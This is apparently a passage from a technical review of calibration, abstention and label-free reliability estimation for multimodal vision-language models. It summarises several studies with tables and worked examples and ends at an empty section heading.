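The direction of miscalibration in classifiers does not reliably predict the direction in multimodal models. Older classifiers were often overconfident, and some recent ones were underconfident. The multimodal models in these experiments were mostly overconfident after instruction training, but their calibration depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Xiao and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen3-VL 4B had an ECE of 0.025 on CLEVR, which shows simple geometric shapes, and 0.794 on MathVision, a set of competition problems. Its accuracy was 92% on CLEVR and 17% on MathVision. Both results are consistent with a model that states about 95% confidence on every question, and its AUROC of 0.52 on CLEVR and 0.50 on MathVision supports this reading. A tester who used CLEVR as the adapted task would have concluded that the model was well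 calibrated.

Rescaling helps, at least on questions like those used to fit it. Chen and colleagues report that temperature scaling lowered ECE on MMBench, most for the models that were worst calibrated at the start. The correction by Dang and colleagues had a similar effect on their benchmarks. But if a model's stated confidence is always 95%, rescaling can only replace that with another constant. The best constant would be 92% on CLEVR and 17% on MathVision, so no single correction would work for both.

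*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on distribution shift. It measures stated confidence on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using both clean pictures and pictures corrupted with blur, noise and similar effects. The models had already been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Each table entry gives the result on clean pictures, then the average over the three most severe levels of corruption. The last column gives results for models whose training also rewarded lower confidence on corrupted pictures and higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones.

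| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 43.7%, 43.6% | 0.354, 0.364 | 0.303, 0.320 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 52.7%, 50.0% | 0.319, 0.342 | 0.287, 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.0%, 61.8% | 0.323, 0.340 | 0.270, 0.294 |

ECE rose under corruption for all three models, as it usually does for classifiers, but only by 0.010 to 0.023, and accuracy barely fell. Either the models are very robust to badly corrupted images, or many of the questions barely depend on the image, which would fit the high text-only scores on MMMU. The test therefore provides little evidence about how confidence behaves when corruption causes errors.

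Cui and colleagues' additional training lowered ECE at every level of corruption, but ECE still rose by 0.015 to 0.024 from clean to severely corrupted images, about as much as before the training. The models became less overconfident in general, with no clear sign that their calibration had become less sensitive to image quality.

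## Experiments on declining to answer

A large multimodal model's confidence is often badly calibrated, but it still gives some indication of which answers are right. The main practical use of that information is to let the model decline questions it would probably get wrong.

### The risk-coverage curve and the cost of an error

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a tester sorts the answers by confidence into five groups of 200. Each row of the table lowers the confidence threshold to include one more group. The last three columns give the total score if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $k$ points.

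| Coverage | Share right in the newest group | Selective risk | $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 1.0% | 196 | 178 | −2 |
| 40% | 95% | 3.0% | 376 | 268 | −812 |
| 60% | 85% | 7.0% | 516 | 138 | −3,642 |
| 80% | 65% | 14.0% | 576 | −432 | −10,512 |
| 100% | 40% | 23.2% | 536 | −1,552 | −22,432 |

The coverage and selective risk columns give the curve of risk against coverage, and the penalty for an error, $k$, determines the best point on it. The model should answer 80% of the questions at $k=1$ and 40% at $k=10$. At $k=100$ it should answer none, because answers are worth giving only if more than 99.01% of them are right, and even the best group falls just short of that.

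Whether adding a group of answers raises the score depends on the accuracy of that group, not on the average accuracy. At 60% coverage, 93% of all the answers given are right, which is above the 91% needed at $k=10$. But only 85% of the answers in the third group, the last one added, are right, so including it halves the score.

### Abstention on questions about photographs

Whitehead and colleagues say they were the first to apply this approach to models that answer questions about pictures. They used four models of the time, which choose from a fixed list of answers and so assign a probability to each one. The simplest rule for abstaining uses the highest of these probabilities as the model's confidence.

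Whitehead and colleagues' learned rule, the Selector, is a small network trained to predict how well an answer will score. It reads the model's internal vectors for the picture, the question, the two combined, and the answer. They divided 214,000 questions from VQAv2 into 86,000 for training the Selector, 22,000 for tuning it and 106,000 for testing. They also tried vector scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but adjusts each class separately. The table shows the coverage each rule reached at 1% risk.

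| Model | Accuracy | Highest probability | Vector scaling | Selector | Perfect abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 66.2% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 62.7% |
| ViLBERT | 69.2% | 7.5% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 65.7% |
| VisualBERT | 70.2% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 11.5% | 66.7% |
| CLIP-ViL | 71.8% | 6.8% | 13.1% | 16.3% | 68.5% |

CLIP-ViL answered almost three quarters of the questions correctly, but with the simplest rule for declining, it could answer only one in fifteen at 1% risk. The Selector more than doubled that share but still left most of the possible coverage unused. Accuracy was a poor guide to coverage at this risk level, since ViLBERT was less accurate than CLIP-ViL but had slightly higher coverage under the simplest rule.

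The Selector helps partly because synonyms such as "skating" and "skateboarding" split the probability between them, and the Selector can learn to group them. It also needs to use the picture and the question together. Versions given only one of the two reached at most 0.02% coverage at 1% risk.

Effective Reliability, a score from the same paper that penalizes wrong answers, shows how much abstention matters when the penalty is high. The table gives CLIP-ViL's score per 100 questions, along with the Selector's coverage and risk at a threshold chosen on separate questions.

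| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering everything | Highest probability | Selector | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 80% | 17.4% |
| 10 | −151.7 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 40% | 5.0% |
| 100 | −2,162.8 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 11% | 0.6% |

With perfect abstention, the score would be 71.8 whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a few mistakes in the answer key could decide the result, so Whitehead and colleagues checked the penalised answers by hand. Most of these answers were wrong, and removing the penalties for the others did not change the ranking of the methods.

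### Coverage in later systems

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, divided the same dataset in a similar way but changed how the model is trained instead of adding a selector. Their method learns a mean and a variance for each weight. To compute confidence at test time, it draws 64 sets of weights, averages the probabilities they give the chosen answer and subtracts the standard deviation. An answer with an average of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.15 gets a confidence of 0.77, lower than the 0.85 for an answer with an average of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.03.

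For BEiT-3 large, which has 79% accuracy, this raised coverage at 1% risk from 32% to 37%. The model reached 32% with ordinary training and its highest answer probability as the only measure of confidence, so most of the improvement over CLIP-ViL's 16% probably came from a better underlying model. BEiT-3 also chooses from a fixed list of 3,129 answers.

A system can also look for more evidence before declining to answer. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024), when a model's answer about a picture is uncertain, a language model asks that model more questions about the picture. If the uncertain answer is "it is raining", for example, the language model might ask about umbrellas and wet pavements. The system keeps the replies that seem reliable and relevant, and gives the original answer only if they support it.

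Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, extended learned selectors to text-generating models available only through an API. The answering model zooms in on parts of the picture and returns these crops with its reasoning. A much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then gives three scores: whether the answer is right, whether the crops show the relevant region, and whether the answer fits what they show. The confidence is the sum of these scores, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An answer that scores 0.9 for correctness but rests on a crop of the wrong region (0.2 and 0.1) gets 0.61, while one that scores 0.8 with good crops (0.9 and 0.9) gets 0.84.

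The selector was trained on the answers of Pixel-Reasoner, a small open model, then applied unchanged to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares its coverage with that of a selector trained only to predict whether the answer is right. Both selectors receive the crops as input.

| Benchmark and risk limit | o3, right or wrong only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini 3 Pro, right or wrong only | Gemini 3 Pro, SIEVES |
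|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, 5% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k, 1% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz, 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| AdVQA, 10% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

The 95% is less impressive than it looks. Gemini was right on 94.3% of V* Bench, so answering every question would almost have met the 5% error limit, and an untrained model prompted to check the answers reached 93.5%. Results were much weaker on VizWiz, which has photographs and questions from blind users. Even when a fifth of the answers could be wrong, the best system answered about one question in nine.

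Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose the risk limits after seeing the results. For each benchmark, they used the strictest limit at which some method covered at least 10%. But coverage averaged over seven limits from 1% to 30% also improved in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so the advantage does not depend on that choice. Individual figures at strict limits are fragile, because if the answer with the highest confidence is wrong, risk can't fall to 1% until 99 right answers have followed it.

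On V* Bench, agreement among five sampled answers covered 59% of questions at 5% risk, against 43% for SIEVES, averaged over the answering models. On HR-Bench-8k at 1% risk, it covered no questions. Agreement among five answers can take only a few values, so if more than 1% of the unanimous answers are wrong, there may be no stricter threshold available. Sampling five answers also cost $9.83 per 100 questions, compared with $1.85 for one answer and a SIEVES score. Combining the two methods gave the best coverage on both benchmarks.

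### Thresholds on new questions

Coverage at a given risk is usually a best case, because the tester chooses the threshold using the test questions' labels, whereas an operator has to set it beforehand. Whitehead and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on one part of VQAv2 kept risk close to the target on another part, but *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) warns that this approach fails under distribution shift.

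Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold that scored best on a small set of held-out questions, with a 2-point penalty for each wrong answer, and used it for o3 on all five benchmarks. SIEVES scored 12.2 on average, and the simpler selector scored 6.6.

The results omit a comparison with a model that answers every question. On HR-Bench-8k, where o3 was right 82% of the time, answering everything would score 82 − 2 × 18, or 46. SIEVES scored 17.9, so its threshold made o3 decline far too many questions it would have got right. On VizWiz, answering everything would score about −59, while SIEVES scored 6.3. Across the five benchmarks, answering everything would average about 7.5, slightly better than the simpler selector and worse than SIEVES. The fixed threshold therefore limited losses on hard questions but greatly reduced scores on easy ones.

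### Permission to say "unknown"

A selector needs labelled answers for training. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, studied a method that takes much less work, which is to add a sentence to the prompt allowing the model to decline. They used two classic tests for classifiers, one with pictures that belong to none of the listed classes and one with pictures that are inherently ambiguous. The figures below come from the preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), and may differ from those in the journal version.

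In the first test, six models had to sort 3,000 ImageNet pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as cat, dog and automobile. Only 1,800 of the pictures belonged to one of these classes, and the prompt included an instruction to reject the rest. In a second version, the models had to classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal. Of the pictures in this version, 1,000 were real ECGs and 500 were random lines.

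The preprint gives precision (of the pictures the model rejected, the share that did not belong) and recall (of the pictures that did not belong, the share the model rejected). These imply the following rejection rates.

| Model | Unlisted objects | Listed objects | Random lines | Real ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | 0.4% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 76% | 1.9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78% | 0.4% | 100% | 34% |
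| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 1.2% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99% | 1.6% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 2.4% | 100% | 89% |

The last three models were close to perfect on ordinary objects. Some models invented an answer when the prompt didn't permit them to decline. Qwen2.5 3B described the waves of a heartbeat in a drawing of random lines and called the heartbeat normal, but it answered "unknown" when the prompt included the extra sentence permitting it to decline.

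GPT-4o mini and the largest Qwen model rejected most of the real ECGs, which Wang and Nalisnick call over-rejection. However, the ECG prompt told models to answer "unknown" both when the picture did not look like an ECG and when they could not classify it. A model that recognises an ECG but can't tell whether it is normal would therefore be right to answer "unknown". Qwen2 7B accepted nearly every real ECG, but this is good only if it can read them, which the test did not measure because it scored rejections rather than diagnoses.

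For the second test, Wang and Nalisnick took 1,000 ImageNet pictures that did belong to the ten classes and corrupted them with noise, blur and similar effects at increasing strength. One prompt asked only for the class. The other also told the model to return "unknown" "if you find an image ambiguous and cannot confidently classify it". With the first prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the noise increased. With the second, the models rejected more of the noisy pictures and were much more accurate on those they still classified.

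The same instruction, which gave the models the option to decline, helped only marginally when they sorted 5,000 galaxy pictures from Galaxy Zoo into four shapes. Volunteers had classified these pictures, so their disagreement shows how ambiguous each one is. The models' accuracy fell as this disagreement rose.

Wang and Nalisnick think that the models lack the specialist knowledge to see that a galaxy is ambiguous. To support this, they had the models describe each picture 20 times and measured how much the descriptions varied. They turned each description into a vector $v_i$ and computed one minus the average similarity between pairs:

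$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

For ImageNet pictures, $D$ rose with the level of corruption and was higher for pictures that the models declined. For galaxy pictures, $D$ did not change with how much the volunteers disagreed. An operator could therefore use $D$ to check, without labels, whether a model is likely to decline the right pictures.

Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation, but the preprint did not compare a model trained on galaxies with one that was not. The kind of ambiguity could also explain the difference. Heavy noise is visible to anyone, so a model could learn to say "unknown" whenever a picture looks damaged, without judging which classes it might belong to. That shortcut would not work for a galaxy that is in focus but lies between two shapes. Testing sharp pictures of everyday objects that people classify differently, such as a cup that might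 be a mug, would help separate these explanations.

The results with ordinary objects may also be a best case, because a violin plainly does not belong in a list of animals and vehicles. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) built a harder test of 2,079 samples by altering answerable questions about pictures so that they no longer had an answer. No system scored above 65% on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. This may partly reflect the difficulty of the answerable questions, since even a model that never abstains can score below 65% on them.

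Prompting a model to reply "unknown" when it is unsure also gives the operator less control than a numerical confidence does. It yields a single point on the risk-coverage curve, so the operator has no threshold to raise if errors become more serious.

### Conditions and classes with different errors

In medicine, an obvious safeguard is for a model to decline doubtful cases and pass them to a doctor. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested this on intensive-care patients in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*. Their classifiers combine a patient's records with a chest X-ray to estimate the probability that the patient has each of 25 conditions. These classifiers are not large multimodal models and do not generate text.

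MedFuse, the best of the basic models, separated patients with and without a condition with an average AUROC of 0.74. When it declined to answer the cases it was least certain about, its AUROC on the rest fell to an average of 0.71 across the possible thresholds, although abstention is supposed to raise it.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the fall to calibration errors that differ between classes. MedFuse's overall ECE was 2%, but it was 49% among patients who had the condition and 9% among those who did not. Across conditions, abstention tended to give worse results when ECE was higher among patients who had the condition. The same was true of two other methods of combining records and X-rays.

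The 49% is weaker evidence of bad calibration than it seems, because separating patients by their true condition makes the error for rare conditions large even when the probabilities are right. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a model answers "no" for everyone with 90% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its error is 90 percentage points among patients who have the condition, where it is always wrong, and 10 points among the others.

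AUROC can also fall without any calibration error. When a condition is rare, the model's most confident cases are mostly patients whose probability of having it is near zero. The few ill patients among them look healthy and are very hard to pick out, so AUROC can get worse even as the share of wrong answers goes down.

A model that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another can do harm, and averaging across the classes can hide these errors completely. One example is a model that classifies 1,000 tumours as benign or malignant.

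| Answer | Confidence | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.9 | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Benign | 0.6 | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Malignant | 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Malignant | 0.6 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Of the 600 answers given with 0.9 confidence, 540 (90%) are right, and of the 400 given with 0.6 confidence, 240 (60%) are right, so ECE is zero. If the model declines to answer when its confidence is below 0.9, overall risk falls from 22% to 10%. Risk falls from 21% to 4% for answers of "benign" but rises from 25% to 40% for answers of "malignant", because the threshold removes the more accurate half of the "malignant" answers. A hospital that looked only at overall risk would miss this increase.

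### Why good calibration is not enough

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a real system with an ideal one that withholds its wrong answers first. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the ideal system makes no errors up to a coverage of $a$. At any higher coverage $c$, it has to give some wrong answers, and its accuracy is $a/c$. The gap is the difference between the ideal and real accuracy at the same coverage. In the tumour example, $a$ is 78%, so the ideal accuracy at 60% coverage is 100%. The real accuracy is 90%, so the gap is 10 points.

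They trace the gap to five sources:

- Some inputs do not determine the answer, as with a picture too blurred for anyone to read.
- The model may be too limited to find the best answer even when the input does determine it.
- The confidence may put answers in the wrong order.
- A finite test set adds sampling error.
- Imperfect training and distribution shift account for the rest.

Calibration bears mainly on the third of these, the ranking error. If $\eta(x)$ is the true chance that the model's answer to $x$ is right, the ranking error at coverage $c$ is

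$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c^{*}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c\bigr]$$

Here $A_c$ is the set of questions that the system answers, and $A_c^{*}$ is the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta$. Suppose nothing except the answer and the confidence distinguishes one tumour from another. The best 600 answers are then the benign ones at 0.9 and the malignant ones at 0.6, of which 570, or 95%, are right. The ranking error is 95% − 90%, or 5 points. The other 5 points of the gap remain in any order, because even the best groups contain errors. (In general, the five terms give an upper limit on the gap, and can add up to more than it.)

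The expected calibration error (ECE) is already zero here, and rescaling the confidence scores would not change the order in which they rank the answers. The tester has to treat "benign" and "malignant" separately, which changes that order.

The experiments mostly fit this account. For MedFuse, temperature scaling left AUROC after abstention at 0.71. Giving more weight to rare conditions during training raised it to 0.76, although overall ECE rose from 2% to 5%. Lechuga López and colleagues add that the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. On BEiT-3 base, Wieczorek and colleagues compared their method with dropout, which gets its 64 predictions by randomly switching off parts of the network. Both had an accuracy of about 74% and an ECE of about 0.02, but at a risk of 0.5% their method answered 18% of questions and dropout answered 13%.

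Vector scaling raised CLIP-ViL's coverage from 7% to 13%, but it adjusts each class separately and so can change how answers rank by confidence. The Selector and SIEVES go further by using information that the original confidence left out. This suggests that a developer who wants better abstention should use labelled data to train a selector before using it to tune the temperature.

### From benchmarks to use

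All of these experiments compared a model's answers with existing labels, and none followed a system in use to see what happened after it declined to answer. Lechuga López and colleagues note this limitation and call for prospective validation that also examines how doctors work with such a system.

The outcome depends heavily on who takes the declined cases. Suppose the tumour classifier answers its 600 confident cases, making 60 errors, and a pathologist takes the other 400. If the pathologist is wrong on 15% of these, which are harder than average, that adds another 60 errors, for a total of 120. If the pathologist would have been wrong on only 2% of the cases that the classifier answered, reading all 1,000 alone would have produced 72 errors. The classifier then saves the pathologist 600 readings but adds 48 errors, a trade-off that cannot be calculated from its selective risk of 10%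 alone.

A field study in pathology would therefore need to record the eventual diagnosis and the pathologist's error rate, both for cases the model answered and for cases it declined. A study of blind people using a phone would also need to record whether they responded to "unknown" by taking a better photograph, calling a friend or guessing.

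## Reliability estimates made without answer keys

Fitting a temperature, training a selector and choosing a threshold all require labelled answers. A firm that wants a model to read photographs of its delivery notes may have thousands of photographs and no answers. It can still observe how confident the model is and whether the model's answers change when the picture changes. But a model can be confident and consistent while being wrong, so any estimate made this way rests on an assumption about how such behaviour relates to accuracy.

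### Neighbours in several models

Park and colleagues define reliability by performance on downstream tasks and propose a way to estimate it when those tasks are unknown. They assume that if several separately trained encoders place an image near the same other images, classifiers built on those encoders will classify it consistently.

Comparing the encoders' vectors directly does not work. Two encoders can arrange all pictures in the same way except that one arrangement is a rotation of the other. Their vectors for a picture then differ greatly, although both support the same predictions. Rotation leaves a picture's neighbours unchanged, so Park and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They take a reference set of pictures and find the $k$ nearest to the test picture in each of $M$ models. Neighbourhood consistency is

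$$\text{NC}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j} \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{|N_i \cup N_j|}$$

where $N_i$ is the set of neighbours in model $i$. The fraction is the number of pictures in both sets divided by the number in either. Here is a small case with three models and four neighbours.

| Test picture | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dogs 1, 2, 3, 4 | dogs 1, 2, 3, 5 | dogs 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.73 |
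| Fox | dogs 1, 2, 3, 4 | cats 1, 2, 3, 4 | dogs 1, 2 and cats 1, 2 | 0.22 |

The fox has close neighbours in every model, so a score based on the distance to the nearest picture would miss the problem. The formula divides by $M^2$ instead of the number of pairs, so the averages become 0.24 and 0.07, and the highest possible score with three models is 1/3. This doesn't change how the pictures rank.

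Park and colleagues prove that if one reference picture lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the test picture in every model, the variance of the predictions for the test picture is at most $(\sqrt{2}L\epsilon + \sigma)^2$. Here $L$ limits how fast a prediction can change as a picture's vector changes, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions for the reference picture. The guarantee limits disagreement between models but not their error, so a picture of a husky in the snow would get a high score if all the encoders placed it among wolves.

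### The cost of several models

Park and colleagues trained ten copies of each encoder from different random starting points, using three training methods and two ResNet sizes. They used 5,000 reference pictures and 100 neighbours. They then trained simple classifiers on the encoders' features and correlated each picture's consistency with its Brier score, with the score reversed so that higher was better. The table averages the Kendall correlations over 12 settings where the classifiers used the encoders' own training dataset and 18 where they used a different one.

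| Score | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency, ten models | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Neighbourhood consistency, one model with added noise | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Length of the vector, one model | 0.13 | 0.09 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.26 means that the score orders 63% of pairs of pictures correctly, and 0.12 means 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual results ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 on the same dataset and from 0.01 to 0.16 on a different one. Park and colleagues also report correlations with the entropy of the classifiers' predictions, which reach 0.42 and 0.26. But entropy measures how undecided the classifiers are, whether or not they are right, so the lower correlations given earlier are more relevant here. The score still has one advantage over the alternatives, because its correlation was positive in every setting, while those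 of several simpler scores were often negative.

Ten copies take ten times the training, which is feasible for a small ResNet but infeasible for almost anyone testing a large multimodal model. Two copies were generally enough to outperform the simpler scores. The single-model version avoids retraining by creating the other copies through random noise added to the weights. With too little noise, all the copies agree on every picture, and with too much, the neighbours become random. Park and colleagues choose the amount that spreads the scores most widely over the pretraining pictures, which requires no labels. The method does require access to the weights, so customers who use a model only through its developer's interface can't apply it.

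The method would also miss much of what affects a large multimodal model's reliability, because it gives a picture the same score whatever question is asked about it and doesn't assess the language model that writes the answer.

### Ranking models by their uncertainty

People often need to choose among several models. In *Ranked from Within*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether uncertainty alone can rank models on a new task. They used nine benchmarks and 47 open models, with 32 models from different series in the main comparison and 15 variants of LLaVA in a separate one.

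Most of the signals come from token probabilities. If token $j$ of an answer has probability $p_j$, its negative log-likelihood is $-\ln p_j$, which is higher for less likely tokens. A tester can take the value for the first token, the average over the answer, or the highest value in the answer, and then average over all questions to get one uncertainty score per model. The model with the lowest score ranks first.

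The choice between averaging the tokens' negative log-probabilities and taking the highest one matters when models format their answers differently. Suppose a model picks option B with a probability of 0.5. If it writes only "B", both values are 0.69. If it writes "B. Columbia" and the two extra tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the average falls to 0.24, although the model is no surer of its answer. The highest value stays at 0.69.

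Tu and colleagues compared these scores with agreement among five sampled answers and with simply ranking models by their accuracy on another benchmark. The table gives each method's rank correlation with true accuracy.

| Signal | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 0.76 | 0.49 (MMMU) | 0.94 (ChartQA) |
| Average over tokens | 0.76 | 0.50 (MMMU) | 0.93 (DocVQA) |
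| First token | 0.73 | 0.56 (RealWorldQA) | 0.84 (AI2D, DocVQA) |
| Agreement among samples | 0.73 | 0.51 (GQA) | 0.90 (ChartQA) |
| Accuracy on another benchmark | 0.60 | 0.30 (OCRVQA) | 0.73 (AI2D) |

The token scores worked best on ChartQA and DocVQA, where models read charts and scanned documents and write short answers. They were much weaker on MMMU's college-level questions. Agreement among samples is useful when a developer doesn't release token probabilities, but the figure here comes from the best of three ways to compare the samples.

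The accuracy baseline is probably too weak. Its 0.60 is the average result of using one other benchmark at a time, whereas a sensible buyer would look at several and give most weight to those that resemble the task. Tu and colleagues provide some help with that choice, having found that pairs of benchmarks with similar question texts tended to rank the models similarly, while similarity between the pictures mattered less. For example, OCRVQA tests reading, as ChartQA and DocVQA do, but its questions are worded differently and it ranked the models differently.

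### Where the ranking fails

Models from the same family are harder to rank when their accuracies are close. Among the 15 LLaVA variants, the least-likely-token score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, but only 0.29 on AI2D. The variants' accuracies differed by more than 20 points on TextVQA and by only 4 on AI2D. Ranking models in the wrong order matters little when they are nearly equal, so the low correlation on AI2D is less serious than it looks. Agreement among samples correlated better with accuracy on AI2D, at 0.63, but worse on TextVQA, at 0.76.

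The ranking fails more seriously when models differ in overconfidence. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 75%, and another is right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 90%. The ranking puts the worse model first. A developer could produce such a model by accident through too much fine-tuning, and Tu and colleagues warn that someone could also do it on purpose to get a higher rank.

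Even a correct ranking does not show whether the best model is good enough. Tu and colleagues tried a method that estimates accuracy itself, using labels from another benchmark. If a model answers 70% of that benchmark correctly, the tester finds the confidence level that 70% of its answers there exceed. If only 55% of its answers on the new task exceed that level, its estimated accuracy on that task is 55%. When used to rank models, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.63 with true accuracy, ranging from 0.28 to 0.95. The estimates depend on confidence having the same meaning on both tasks, which was far from true in the earlier results for Qwen3-VL on simple shapes and competition mathematics.

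Labelling a few answers is a strong alternative. With 50 labelled questions from the new task, the correlation was 0.92 on TextVQA and 0.98 on ChartQA, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for the least-likely-token score. The labels did slightly worse on AI2D (0.89 against 0.92) and much worse on MMMU (0.35 against 0.56). They also give a rough accuracy for each model, which a ranking doesn't, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A firm that can label 50 delivery notes should probably do so before relying on uncertainty scores.

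### Altered pictures and questions

A tester can assess the reliability of an individual answer by altering the input and observing how the model's response changes. Unlike repeated sampling on an unchanged input, this method uses knowledge of how the alteration should affect the correct answer. *FESTA* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) uses two kinds of altered input: equivalent inputs, which should leave the answer the same, and complementary inputs, which should change it.

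Take a picture of a cat and a car with the question "Is the cat to the left of the car?" The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's original answer.
2. Make 14 versions of the picture, for example in greyscale or with slight blur, and pair each with 4 rewordings of the question. This gives 56 equivalent inputs.
3. Make 56 complementary inputs by reversing the question, so that it asks whether the cat is to the right. The new wording avoids "not", because models often handle negation badly.
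4. Compute the share $p_{\text{same}}$ of equivalent inputs on which the model repeats its answer, and the share $p_{\text{changed}}$ of complementary inputs on which it gives a different one.

The uncertainty is

$$U = -\ln p_{\text{same}} - \ln p_{\text{changed}}$$

Suppose model G repeats its answer on all 56 equivalent inputs but changes it on only 7 of the 56 complementary ones. Its uncertainty is $0 + 2.08 = 2.08$. Model H repeats its answer on 45 of the equivalent inputs and changes it on 45 of the complementary ones, so its uncertainty is 0.44. A test of consistency alone would rate G as more reliable, although G seems to answer "yes" regardless of the question.

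Bhattacharya and colleagues tested five open models on questions about the positions of objects, 143 from BLINK and 100 from VSR. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

| Source of confidence | BLINK | VSR |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Variation among repeated samples | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Variation across equivalent pictures and questions | 0.69 | 0.62 |
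| FESTA | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The gain depends on knowing how the answer should change. When Bhattacharya and colleagues scored the same altered inputs with ordinary entropy, the averages were only 0.68 and 0.54. Entropy measures how varied the replies are, so it can't distinguish a model that always changes its answer to the reversed question from one that never does.

Some individual results rest on very few errors. Qwen2.5-VL was right on 95% of the VSR questions, so its AUROC of 0.92 is based on only about five wrong answers. The improvement across all ten combinations of model and dataset is much better evidence. The method also needs less computation than it first appears, because eight inputs of each kind gave nearly the same results as 56.

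Valid alterations are hard to make. Converting an image to greyscale is valid for a question about position but not for one about colour. Changing "left" to "right" in a question should change the answer only if the cat is on one side of the car. A model that sees the cat on the car's roof can correctly answer "no" to both versions. Bhattacharya and colleagues used some human supervision and limited the tests to multiple-choice questions. Extending the method to a paragraph of description would require working out how each claim in it should change.

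The procedure can't detect errors at all when the model's wrong answers are consistent with each other. Suppose the cat is on the left and the model consistently confuses left with right. It answers "no" to the original question and every equivalent version, and "yes" to every reversed one. The model's uncertainty is then zero even though all its answers are wrong.

### Errors that survive the alterations

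In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (August 2026), Khanbayov and Kurban work out which errors a given set of alterations can miss. They study charts because a program can change a chart's data, redraw the chart, and calculate exactly how the right answer should change.

Let $a$ be the right answer and $e(a)$ the model's answer, where $e$ describes a systematic misreading. An edit to the data turns the right answer into $\varphi(a)$. The tester doesn't know $a$, but can apply $\varphi$ to the model's original answer and expect $\varphi(e(a))$ on the edited chart. The model actually gives $e(\varphi(a))$. The error is invisible when

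$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a))$$

The equation means that misreading the chart and then applying the edit gives the same number as applying the edit and then misreading the chart. Changing the colours doesn't change the right answer, so $\varphi(a) = a$ and the equation holds for every misreading $e$. Recolouring therefore can't expose a misreading that doesn't depend on colour, however many versions the tester draws.

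If a model reads a bar with a true height of 40 as 50, a tester who doubles the data expects the new reading to be 100, and one who adds 20 expects 70.

| Misreading | Original | New colours | Data doubled | 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Multiplies by 1.25 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Always answers 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Doubling the true value detects a model that always adds 10 to it. Detecting a model that multiplies the value requires a different edit, such as adding 20. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that such a pair of edits detects every error of the form $e(a) = \alpha a + \beta$, where $a$ is the true value and $e(a)$ is the model's reading. If one edit multiplies $a$ by $c \neq 1$ and the other adds $\delta \neq 0$, the new readings differ from those expected from the original reading by $\beta(1-c)$ and $\delta(\alpha-1)$. Both differences are zero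 only if $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, which means the model reads the value correctly.

The proof assumes exact comparison, but the working version allows a 5% difference between numbers. A model that adds 4 to every value reads 40 as 44. On the doubled chart it reads 84, which is within 5% of the expected 88. It also passes when the tester adds 20, so a reading that is 10% too high gets through both checks.

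### How often models are consistently wrong

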